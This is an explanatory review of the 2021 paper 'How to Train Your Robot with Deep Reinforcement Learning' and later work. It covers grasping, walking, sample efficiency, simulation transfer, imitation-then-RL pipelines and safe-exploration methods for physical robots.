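# "How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning": the 2021 lessons paper by Ibarz, Levine and colleagues

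## The paper and the robot experiments behind it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to earn more reward over time. Deep RL stores that behaviour in a neural network. Much deep RL research has used video games and simulated bodies, where attempts are quick and easy to repeat. A physical robot can't run faster than real time, it wears out, and someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt. In *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Ibarz, Tan and colleagues describe what they learned from training real robots with deep RL.

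Of the six authors, Julian Ibarz and Jie Tan worked at Robotics at Google, and Mrinal Kalakrishnan and Peter Pastor at Everyday Robots, part of Google's sister company X. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine held posts at Google as well as at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, respectively. The *International Journal of Robotics Research* published the article in April 2021 (volume 40, issue 4-5, pages 698 to 721), and the authors posted a free preprint that February. They wrote for roboticists who want to use deep RL and machine learning researchers who want to work with robots, since each group finds the other's field hard to enter. They built the article on case studies from their own work, rather than writing another comprehensive literature review, and followed these with a long discussion of the problems they had met.

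### Reinforcement learning in a bin of objects

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which a robot arm had to lift one object out of a bin of assorted objects. The experiment illustrates most of the terms used here.

At each time step the robot receives an observation, which consists of a colour image from a camera over its shoulder, whether the gripper is open, and the gripper's height. It then takes an action, which can be a small movement of the gripper, a turn about the vertical axis, a command to open or close, or a command to end the attempt. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Each attempt is called an episode and lasts at most 20 steps. The reward is 1 if the gripper holds an object above a set height at the end, and 0 if it doesn't. Each earlier step subtracts 0.05, so faster grasps score higher. For example, a grasp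 that succeeds on the eleventh step scores 0.5 in total.

Nearly all of the useful information arrives at the end, which leaves the question of which of the eleven moves deserved the credit. A value function deals with this by estimating the future reward to expect from a situation. QT-Opt uses the kind that scores a situation $s$ and an action $a$ together, a Q-function, and in outline its training pushes the estimate towards

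$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward for this step, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. Estimates improve backwards from the end of the episode. The network first learns that lifting a gripped block is worth about 1, then that closing the gripper around the block is nearly as good, then that hovering above it is promising. To act, the robot's software draws 64 random candidate actions, scores them with the Q-function, fits a bell curve to the best six, draws 64 more from that curve and picks from the top.

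Each time the policy changes, on-policy methods have to discard the grasps collected under the older policy and collect new ones, while off-policy methods can keep using the old ones. Kalashnikov and colleagues ruled out on-policy learning because they could not practically re-collect grasps on a wide range of objects after every update.

The other big division is between model-free and model-based methods. QT-Opt is model-free, so it learns how valuable a push is without learning to predict where the pushed object will end up. Model-based methods learn to predict this and use the predictions to plan. They usually need less data. Their characteristic failure is that the planner picks actions whose results the model overestimates, and the robot carries them out.

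### Manipulation and the shape-sorting cube

The oldest experiment behind the paper comes from *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015). A PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to push a red block through the matching hole of a child's shape-sorting cube, using a network that turned camera images and joint readings directly into motor commands. The network had about 92,000 parameters, while model-free policy search methods of the time worked poorly with more than 100.

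Their solution, guided policy search, splits the job in two. The robot's left arm held the cube and moved it between nine positions within a rectangle of 16 by 10 centimetres, so the software always had the cube's exact location. For each position, the algorithm trained a separate local policy that took this location as an input and used no camera. These simple policies set the motor command at each moment $t$ to a linear function of the state of the arm and cube, $u_t = K_t x_t + k_t$, plus noise for exploration. After a few trials, the algorithm fitted a linear model of how the state had changed and used it to solve for better values of $K_t$ and $k_t$.

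The network then learned by supervised learning to give the same commands from images alone. Copying alone would not have been enough, because a small error takes the arm somewhere the local policies never took it, and there the network makes a larger error. The method therefore alternates between retraining the local policies to stay near what the network currently does and retraining the network on the new data, until their commands match.

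For the cube, this took 171 trials of five seconds each, or about 15 minutes of movement. The final policy succeeded in 96.3% of 27 trials at the nine training positions and 91.7% of 36 trials at new ones. Levine and colleagues also tried the conventional arrangement, in which a separately trained vision system gives the controller the target's position, but it never got the block in. That vision system was accurate to about a centimetre, while many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres.

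Ibarz and colleagues put the total time for such image-based tasks at 2–3 hours, including resets and network training. The original paper reports 3–4 hours per policy, most of it computation. The method is fast by either figure, but its speed depends on laboratory conditions in which the true state of the scene is measured during training and the scene returns to the same few starting positions. Stacking Lego blocks took about 10 minutes with this family of methods and a little over two hours with a model-free one. This advantage shrinks as tasks get more varied, because the number of trials that guided policy search needs generally grows in proportion to the number of starting positions, while a model-free learner can share experience between them.

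A second manipulation method, visual foresight, trains a network to predict the camera images that a series of actions will produce, using recordings of a robot moving objects around unattended. A person then specifies a goal, for instance with a picture of the finished scene, and the robot searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to that goal. One model can therefore serve many tasks without a separate reward function for each.

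### Grasping with QT-Opt

QT-Opt is the largest of the experiments and the one the paper draws on most. Seven industrial arms, each with a two-finger gripper and a single uncalibrated camera, practised grasping about 1,000 different objects, with four to ten in front of each arm at a time. Data collection took about 800 robot hours over four months, much of it with nobody in the room.

A random policy would almost never have lifted anything, and a Q-function can't learn to rank actions from failures alone. The team therefore wrote a crude randomised script that favoured sensible grasps. The script made 200,000 attempts and succeeded 15–30% of the time. Kalashnikov and colleagues report that the learned policy took over data collection when it reached 50% success. Ibarz and colleagues later give a lower threshold, 20% or above, as a rule of thumb.

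A policy trained only on stored grasps succeeded 86% of the time on new objects. The 2021 paper says there were 500,000 stored grasps, while the original paper reports 580,000 and a success rate of 87%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The robots then made 28,000 more grasps with the latest policy as training continued, and success rose to 96%. Each of the seven arms made 102 attempts in the test that produced these figures.

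So adding about 5% more data removed more than two thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues offer the plausible guess that fresh attempts expose actions the Q-function overrates, which older data may not contain. They also concede that the dataset grew over several experiments, each reusing the last one's data, which limits how well they could control the real-world comparisons.

An earlier self-supervised system, trained on 900,000 grasps to maximise only the success of the next grasp, scored 78% on the same test. QT-Opt's lead was smaller on a harder test, in which a single robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. QT-Opt succeeded on 76% of its grasps and cleared the bin in two of five runs, while the older system succeeded on 72% and cleared it in one of five. The last few objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner.

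Because training rewarded the whole episode, the robot learned behaviors that nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to get a better hold, letting go and gripping again when an object began to slip, and following a ball that rolled away. Besides the image, the policy received two hand-picked inputs, the state of the gripper and its height. In a comparison that used the stored data and shorter training, a policy that received only the image had a 53% success rate. Adding the gripper's state raised this to 58%, and adding its height as well raised it to 70%.

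Ibarz and colleagues draw three lessons from the project. Grasping that generalises needs a lot of varied data, so a system must be able to reuse everything it has collected. Collecting a small amount of fresh data at the end is also worthwhile. All three lessons come from one kind of task, grasping objects in a bin from above, where a dropped object generally stays within reach.

### Walking with Minitaur

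The third case study is about Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg. It weighs about 7 kg and is 0.60 m long, according to *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020). Some of the work on it began in simulation, but the two most relevant results here came from training from scratch on the physical robot.

The first comes from Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used soft actor-critic, a model-free, off-policy algorithm in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) are Q-functions that judge them. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

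$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,\right]$$

The second term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight it gets. With too little variety, a learner can settle into a bad habit, such as diving forward and falling over. The right balance between reward and entropy differs between tasks. In simulation, Minitaur needed rewards scaled about a hundred times higher than standard benchmark tasks did, and searching for such a setting on hardware would require a new training run for each guess. Haarnoja and colleagues had the algorithm adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the average entropy at a target, and the same settings then worked for both the benchmarks and the simulated Minitaur.

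The reward was the distance walked, measured by motion capture cameras, minus penalties for jerky movement, for rolling sideways and for folding the front legs under the body. After about 400 episodes of at most ten seconds, Minitaur walked at 0.32 metres per second. Training took two hours, including about 53 minutes of movement (160,000 control steps at 50 per second). A person had to reset the robot whenever it fell or ran out of floor. Although it had trained only on flat ground, it completed ten out of ten trials on slopes, wooden blocks and steps.

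The second result cut the required data to five minutes. Ibarz and colleagues credit it to a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues, which used a model-based method. A network learned to predict how the robot's state would change, and a planner used those predictions to test sequences of actions. Because the robot kept moving during planning, the planner started from the state the model predicted the robot would be in when the plan was ready.

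*A Walk in the Park* (2022) suggests that good implementation, not just the model, accounts for some of the drop from two hours to five minutes. In that paper, legged robots learned to walk on grass, forest trails and mattresses in about 20 minutes with model-free actor-critic algorithms and a careful combination of existing techniques. The comparison is loose because the terrains differ.

### How far the case studies can carry the lessons

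These experiments came from Berkeley as well as Google. The cube study's authors were all at Berkeley. The QT-Opt team came from Google and X, and two of its members had Berkeley affiliations. Google Brain and Berkeley worked together on the soft actor-critic experiments with Minitaur. The group of researchers is still small, and Levine co-wrote all three papers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) object that the case studies Ibarz, Levine and colleagues used in the 2021 paper were "drawn only from their own research". They contrast this with their own survey, which graded published work by how far it had got outside the laboratory, from simulation only to commercial products. Ibarz, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their article "naturally includes numerous opinions" and say they tried to ground their recommendations in evidence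 and discuss alternatives.

Admitting this doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of cases affects which methods look good. The results above came from off-policy or model-based learning on real hardware. In the wider sample that Tang and colleagues examined, the more mature systems had often been trained in simulation and then used on the robot without further training, and on-policy algorithms were the most common in walking and navigation. But people writing about their own systems can report where those systems fail. Ibarz and colleagues tested soft actor-critic and QT-Opt with different delays between sensing and acting. Both learned efficiently with no delay but failed when the delay grew.

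Delay is one of twelve challenges under which the paper arranges its advice:

1. Reliable and stable learning
2. Sample efficiency, or learning from fewer attempts
3. Use of simulation
4. Side-stepping exploration, by giving the learner a head start
5. Generalisation to new objects and settings
6. Avoiding model exploitation
7. Robot operation at scale
8. Asynchronous control, or acting while still computing
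9. Setting goals and specifying rewards
10. Multi-task learning and meta-learning, or using some tasks to speed up others
11. Safe learning
12. Robot persistence, the ability to keep collecting data and training with little human help

Four of them organise what follows: sample efficiency, safe learning, robot persistence and the specification of rewards.

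## Getting enough experience to learn from

Deep RL often needs tens of millions of samples to learn a useful walking gait, which Ibarz and colleagues say would take months to collect on a real robot. The algorithm's settings are rarely right the first time, so the total time can be several times longer. Engineers can reduce the time on the robot by choosing an algorithm that learns more from each attempt, training in a simulator, or using demonstrations and hand-written controllers to guide early learning.

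### Getting more out of each attempt

As a rule of thumb, Ibarz and colleagues say that off-policy methods need about a tenth as much data as on-policy methods, and that model-based methods could need about a tenth as much as off-policy ones. By that rule, a task that takes an on-policy learner 100 hours would take about ten hours off-policy and could take about one hour with a learned model.

The first way to reduce how much new experience a robot needs is to reuse old data. An on-policy method adjusts the policy according to how that policy's latest attempts turned out, so older attempts don't help. A Q-function learns from records of single steps, each containing the situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. A record stays true whichever policy chose the action, so the software can train on it hundreds of times. While QT-Opt's robots collected their final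 grasps, the software ran up to 15 updates for every new step, each on 32 recorded steps, so it used recorded steps up to 480 times per new step.

Both factors of ten are rough estimates. With careful tuning, on-policy methods needed only two or three times as much data as off-policy ones on some tasks. On-policy methods also tend to be more stable and less sensitive to poorly chosen settings. The fast model-free training in *A Walk in the Park* suggests that the gain from a learned model may also be less than tenfold.

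Reuse has limits too. If the software trains too often on too few attempts, the network overfits them, and the right ratio of training to attempts varies by task. Training on stored data alone causes a worse problem. The Q-function's training target includes the value of the best next action, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and this maximum covers actions that no robot has tried. The network's estimates for those actions are guesses. The maximum selects guesses that are too high, and training passes the error back to earlier steps. New attempts would correct this, as they probably did for QT-Opt, but offline training has none. Ibarz and colleagues warn that offline training can become unstable when the policy's behaviour drifts too far from the stored data, and in 2021 they could point only to early work on a solution.

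Model-based planners are prone to the same kind of error, known as model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicts that a hard shove at the rim will slide a mug across a table, the planner will choose that shove. Small errors also add up over long plans, especially after the robot touches something, when the real and predicted movements can quickly diverge. The authors' remedies include collecting data on a broad mix of actions, retraining the model on cases it got wrong, planning only a short way ahead, replanning often, and restricting plans to the kinds of movement the model has data on. They consider these remedies good enough in practice, but they also blame model errors for the uneven performance of visual foresight.

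### Practising in simulation

Data is easy to collect in a simulator. The simulator runs much faster than real time, in many copies at once, and nobody has to pick the robot up when it falls. Minitaur could learn to walk in simulation in two to three hours. But policies trained in a simulator usually do badly on the real robot, a loss of performance called the reality gap.

Researchers did not agree on the main cause of the gap between simulation and reality. Proposed causes included wrong physical parameters, effects that the simulator leaves out, and randomness in the world. After many experiments with legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues attributed most of the gap to inaccurate motor models and missing delays. With better models of both, they transferred agile gaits from the simulator to the robot without collecting any data on it.

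Delay also makes learning on real robots harder. Standard RL theory assumes that the world stands still between an observation and the action that follows. On a robot, sensing, computing and moving take anywhere from milliseconds to seconds, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The best action then depends partly on earlier commands that haven't taken effect yet, which a single observation doesn't show. The fix is to give the policy a short history of observations and actions. Ibarz and colleagues found this as effective as a network with built-in memory, and simpler.

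When properties are hard to measure, engineers can use domain randomisation, varying things like friction, lighting and textures at random during training. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real robot. However, wide variation can lower performance, and making up for this may require a larger network.

The paper's best example of simulation reducing the need for real-world data is a 2019 grasping system by James and colleagues, which used the QT-Opt algorithm. They trained a network to turn simulated images with random colours and lighting into a plain, standard rendering of the same scene. The network also converted the real robot's camera images into this standard style, so a policy trained only in simulation could act on them. The policy succeeded on 70% of real grasps with no real training data. After training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded on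 91%, which had previously taken more than 500,000.

That is a hundredfold reduction in real grasps, so simulation replaced most of the practice. The failure rate fell from 30% to 9%, while QT-Opt reached 4% with its full set of half a million real grasps.

Legged walking seems to have gone further in this direction since then, according to the survey by Tang and colleagues. On-policy algorithms are popular for walking, which makes sense when samples are so easy to collect that needing ten times as many hardly matters and stability is more important. The paper's ranking of algorithms by data use is therefore mainly useful to people who have to train on hardware.

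### Demonstrations and scripts

None of this helps if the robot never earns a reward, which is why the QT-Opt team scripted the first grasps. Finding behaviour that earns any reward is called the exploration problem, and it is the subject of much RL research. Ibarz and colleagues argue that roboticists can often avoid the problem by starting from a recording of a person doing the task or from a crude hand-written controller.

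The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train the policy to copy them and then switch to RL. Copying suffers from compounding errors, a problem also faced in guided policy search. After the switch, RL usually begins with a lot of random exploration, which can quickly erase what the policy has learned and leave it no better than a random one.

Alternatively, one can add the demonstrations to an off-policy learner's stored data. But demonstrations show almost only good actions, and a Q-function also needs bad ones for comparison. Without them, it may learn that holding a plug in front of the socket is valuable but not which movements get the plug there. A script can generate many examples of both, and the QT-Opt team aimed for roughly equal numbers of successes and failures.

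Joint training gives a stronger signal. Throughout training, the RL objective includes a penalty for departing from the demonstrations. The policy generally stays close to what the demonstrator did, which is a drawback if the demonstrator was slow or clumsy.

Residual learning keeps a hand-written controller running and has the robot learn a correction to it:

$$\pi_{\text{final}}(s) = \pi_{\text{scripted}}(s) + \pi_{\text{learned}}(s)$$

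If the script makes the robot reach two centimetres too far to the left, the learned part can shift the movement two centimetres to the right. It can also cancel the script entirely, so in principle a poor script doesn't limit the final result. But someone has to write the script, which is manageable for reaching into a bin and much harder for folding a shirt.

Demonstrations cause fewer problems in model-based RL, where the model learns from them what happens in the important parts of the task. One robot trained with demonstrations learned to perform new tasks with tools it had never encountered.

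### Imitation first, RL second

Google's researchers continued large-scale RL for a while. MT-Opt (2021) extended QT-Opt from grasping to several manipulation tasks, and in 2023 Herzog and colleagues described a fleet of mobile robots that learned to sort waste in office buildings. RT-1, published between the two in 2022, learned by copying demonstrations. Some researchers worked on both RL and imitation. Karol Hausman co-wrote all three papers, and Chelsea Finn co-wrote MT-Opt and RT-1. Imitation then became the usual starting point for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

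Levine had argued in lectures that RL was often better than imitation, even for robots. By 2025 he had co-founded Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose models at that point learned only by imitation. When Patel asked about this in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine answered that learning from one's own experience takes far too long without prior knowledge. Imitation supplies that knowledge, and RL can then build on it. Language models had gone through the same two stages.

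Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, tested this order on real robots. They started with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and trained it to copy 336.6 hours of demonstrations. They then trained it with offline RL on 652.5 hours of stored data, including those demonstrations. Finally, 16 two-armed robots practised eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in total, while a single shared policy learned from their combined experience. The only reward was a 1 for completing the task, and people took over when a robot needed correction.

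The method guards against overrated actions in two ways. For the Q-function's target, it avoids the maximum over all possible actions. It estimates how the values of the stored actions are spread and picks a point on that spread, near the middle during offline training and higher up later. The target therefore stays within the range of things that someone or some robot has tried. For the policy, it aims at

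$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the imitation policy and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the result closer to it. The formula multiplies the two terms, so an action that the imitation policy would practically never take needs an enormous Q-value to become likely. This resembles joint training, and it probably has the same weakness in a milder form.

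Four of the tasks involved restocking a grocery shop. The others were making Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each typically took three to five minutes. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained policies with HG-DAgger, which copies human corrections as well as demonstrations, and RECAP, the offline RL method behind Physical Intelligence's π*0.6.

| Training method | Grocery tasks (success rate) | Long tasks (stepwise score) | Average of all eight |
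|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Each long-task score is an average over the task's steps, not a success rate. Evaluators gave a step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a flawed one or one that took a second try, and 0 for a failure. A robot that completes six of seven steps but fails to serve the tea scores 0.86. Wang and colleagues call the 0.95 an average success rate, but half of the scores in it are these step averages.

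The four hours were also only the last part of the data collection. Besides the demonstrations, the stored data included 188 hours in which people deliberately steered robots into difficult situations and 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies. Fleet practice added about 9% to this data and cut the shortfall on long tasks from 0.21 to 0.09. A small batch of fresh grasps had helped QT-Opt in a similar way. HG-DAgger had the same 60 robot-hours of practice but couldn't learn from the stored failures. Some of the gap between it and the RL method therefore comes from extra data, though being able to use failures is a large part of the case for RL.

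### A fleet that copies its own successes

Some of these gains may not require a value function. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which also used real robots, a policy improved by copying the fleet's successful attempts. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from just before the attempt ended, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the policy on those moments more often.

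The largest fleet, of 96 robots, was trained to put a phone, its accessories and a manual into a box and close it, and success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across this and four other tasks, which used smaller fleets, average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. These are true success rates, from 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. The method also beat two other RL methods by about 12 percentage points on average, but one of those learned on a single robot and the other had only one round of training, so the margin may be due more to the fleet than to the algorithm.

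With eight robots, the policies for phone packaging and stool assembly ended up worse than they started. Phone packaging reached 86.7% with sixteen robots. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data as well as more variety, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Before this stage, people had put a lot of work into demonstrating the tasks and correcting the robots. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and the corrections raised it to 81.0%. Six people who steered the robots remotely on the same five tasks also succeeded about 81% of the time. On average, imitation brought the robots to roughly the level of their human operators, and learning from their own experience raised their success rate well above that.

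This is good evidence for the 2021 judgement that robot learning can progress before exploration is solved, because human operators can do the hard part of the exploring. Exploration is still a problem for tasks that nobody can demonstrate and that the starting policy never completes.

### Does variety bring generalisation?

Ibarz and colleagues also held that deep RL has no special difficulty with generalisation. A robot may need to train on thousands of objects to handle any object, and a policy may need to train on thousands of variations of an arm to work on any arm. Levine offers some support from imitation learning in a podcast interview, Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). He and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their robot data and trained one model on all of it. In the laboratories that tried the model, its success rate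 was on average 50% higher than that of their own specialised systems.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested the claim for RL, entirely in simulation. They had the policy π0.5 practise picking up household objects in between 1 and 144 combinations of object and room, then tested it on combinations it hadn't practised. It initially succeeded about 30% of the time on the practice tasks. Practising a single task made it worse at picking up other objects. With more tasks, the methods that learned a Q-function beat the starting policy by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and up to 39 with new objects.

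The kind of variety mattered as much as the amount. Practising with one object in 16 rooms barely helped with new objects, while practising with more objects, in one room each, helped with both new objects and new rooms. Skills carried over best between similar shapes. The robot got better at picking up knives once the practice set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. But the method with the best overall results picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time after the largest training run, well below its starting rate. On a second set of tasks that differed more from one another, wider practice reduced forgetting but brought no real gains on new tasks. So variety helps a robot generalise, as long as the practice includes something close to the new case.

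Copying successful attempts did much worse here than in the 96-robot experiments. One possible reason is that the starting policy failed 70% of the time, so it produced few successes to copy and many failures that only a value function can use. The two RL studies also disagree on whether to estimate a single value or a spread of values. Wang and colleagues found that estimating a single value lowered their long-task score from 0.91 to 0.78. Korniak and colleagues found it more reliable when training on many tasks.

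### Where the data will come from

In 2021, Ibarz and colleagues expected that robots could collect far more labelled experience than people could label by hand, because a robot can check for itself whether it is holding something. QT-Opt's half a million stored grasps were already in the same range as ImageNet, the standard collection of about a million hand-labelled images.

That hasn't happened yet in the leading systems. People steered or guided the robots for about 80% of the stored hours in Learning While Deploying. In the 96-robot experiments, operators marked every attempt as a success or a failure, although this is far less work than demonstrating the task. Levine told Patel that Physical Intelligence's robot data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text. Human labelling has become easier, because once a policy has basic skills, a person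 can correct it by saying what it should do next, without taking over the controls.

Levine still expects robots to supply most of the data eventually. Levine told Automated that real-world data is "not actually that costly" and that collecting it is no harder than building a house or a bridge. With a million robots at work, the difficulty would be deciding which data to throw away. Levine sees simulation as a useful supplement for models that have already learned from a lot of real data. Levine told Patel that a system can rehearse using experience it makes up for itself, but can't learn anything new about the world from it.

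Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, depends on this being right, but real data is still hard enough to collect that it shapes research. Korniak and colleagues stayed in simulation because of the scale of their work, even though one of the two lead investigators is also at Physical Intelligence. A single training run on all 144 of their tasks took 28,800 attempts.

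## Keeping the robot from harm while it learns

A robot can find a better action only by trying ones it hasn't tried before, and some of those will wear out a gearbox, topple the robot or drive its arm into a table. Ibarz and colleagues use "safety" to mean avoiding damage to the robot and its surroundings, both during training and when the finished policy runs. Damage also interrupts learning, because a robot that has lost part of its range of motion needs a person to repair it before it can collect more data. The paper describes five remedies.

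### Restricting, smoothing and recovering

The simplest remedy is to let the policy choose only from safe actions. QT-Opt's software does this by rejecting the unsafe actions among its random candidates. For example, if a candidate would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left when the edge of the permitted volume above the bin is 6 centimetres away, the software discards it. It also rejects movements that the arm's joints can't make, and it limits the arm's speed. These checks rely on a geometric model of the robot and the bin, which leaves out the objects that the robot has to touch, so a force sensor at the gripper stops the arm on impact. The learning algorithm processes the interrupted movement as an action that fell short.

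This works well for grasping, where stopping the arm does little harm. Legged robots are harder to protect this way because a leg movement that is safe when the robot is balanced can make it fall when it is off balance.

The next remedy is to smooth the robot's movements. Robots usually explore by adding random noise to their commands. If the noise at each step is unrelated to the last, the motors jerk back and forth, which can damage them and the gearbox. Engineers can penalise jerky motion, use noise that changes gradually, have the robot imitate a smooth reference movement, or filter the commands. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, a filter damped oscillations in Minitaur's motor commands that were faster than five cycles a second.

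For walking, Ibarz and colleagues prefer a trajectory generator, which produces a smooth, repeating leg motion that the neural network then adjusts. This takes less tuning than adding terms to the reward, but the task has to be rhythmic. Smooth motion also doesn't prevent the robot from walking into a wall.

The third remedy is to recognise danger early and hand over to a recovery policy. Fixed rules can check for an imminent collision or excessive motor power, but they need careful tuning and many sensors. Alternatively, a network can learn to predict danger. In the paper's walking example, the walking policy acts while the robot is balanced, and a stand-up policy takes over when a learned Q-function predicts a fall. Training the two policies and the Q-function together greatly reduced the number of falls. However, a network needs examples of falls to learn to predict them.

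### Constraints, and whether they keep a robot upright

One could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something unsafe. The difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. If it's too small the robot keeps falling, and if it's too large the robot learns little else. The fourth remedy, constrained RL, replaces the penalty with a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

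Here $c$ is a cost for unsafe behaviour and $d$ is the most that the policy may incur on average. The Minitaur team used a version that measures how far the robot's body is from tilting too much:

$$f = \min\left(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\right)$$

Pitch is forward or backward tilt, and roll is sideways tilt. The constraint requires the expected value of $f$ to be at least zero at every time step. The algorithm enforces this by adding a penalty term to the reward and maximising $r + \lambda f$. It raises the weight $\lambda$ when the robot breaks the limit and lowers it when the robot is well within the limit.

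Ibarz and colleagues write that if the robot stays within the constraints throughout training, it is "guaranteed to stay upright". That is true only because a robot that never tilts more than 15 degrees forward hasn't fallen over, and the method doesn't ensure that the robot stays within the limits. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts in response to violations, so some have to happen first. The constraint also applies to an average. Suppose that at a given moment the robot is pitched at 5 degrees in nine attempts out of ten, 10 degrees inside the limit, and lies at 90 degrees in the tenth, 75 degrees outside it. The average margin is +1.5 degrees, so the policy satisfies the constraint despite falling in one attempt out of ten.

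In simulated training runs, the constrained learner fell about 40 times, compared with more than 100 times for the same algorithm with no safety term. The best hand-tuned fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but the constraint doesn't need that tuning. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that overly tight limits restrict exploration and can slow learning.

The fifth remedy addresses the risk that a finished policy may do something dangerous in a situation it didn't train on. Ibarz, Levine and colleagues use domain randomisation and also push the simulated robot during training, sometimes in the most disruptive way possible. They then test the policy in new simulated situations. Occasionally, a robot that had passed these tests still misbehaved in the real world, and hard-coded limits on things like torque, acceleration and self-collision shut it down.

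### Can the robot tell when to hand over?

Ibarz and Finn also worked on recovery policies with Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*. In this method, a task policy pursues only the reward, while a recovery policy tries only to reduce danger. A safety critic decides which of them acts by estimating the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

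where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is already violating a constraint and 0 otherwise. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations, which people can produce under supervision, for example by steering a robot towards the nearest obstacle. The method did much worse without this training. In one simulated task, lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded steps were enough.

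Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move its tool to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. When violations occurred, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot away from it. The researchers find this encouraging because the robot could call a human supervisor instead, though that would help only if the supervisor could react in time.

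A critic can also miss the danger, particularly in situations its data doesn't cover. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a critic that estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk is high or there is little evidence. They tested this on a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching parts of a motherboard. Each method had three training runs of three hours.

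| Method | Unsafe events per run | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a system for RL on real robots, with no safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery policy with a standard safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using the risk estimate only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Nearly all of the improvement over the standard critic came from the uncertainty estimate. The gain was smaller in a simulated task where the robot carried a nut to a peg, with unsafe events falling from 358 to 310. Even with SEVI, the real robot had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. When the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cables, the critic caught only 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu say the method can't guarantee zero violations.

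### Rules and ropes

Simple rules can replace the learned critic when a task has one obvious safe path. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded a single demonstration that avoided obstacles. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of that path, the software returns it to the path, unless that would mean going backwards. If the hand gets stuck near the object, the software returns it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration. In most of the experiments, the corrections stopped permanently once the robot completed an episode with fewer than ten of them.

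With the corrections switched off for testing, the robots succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. SERL, with the same training time and 20 demonstrations, failed every attempt on four of the tasks. Both parts of the method are necessary. Without the recovery rule, the method did worse than SERL because the path-following rule could steer the robot into positions where it got stuck.

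These results are better evidence of faster learning than of safety, because Liu and colleagues didn't report how often the robots hit things. They note that a single demonstration can't show the robot how to recover from many kinds of failure.

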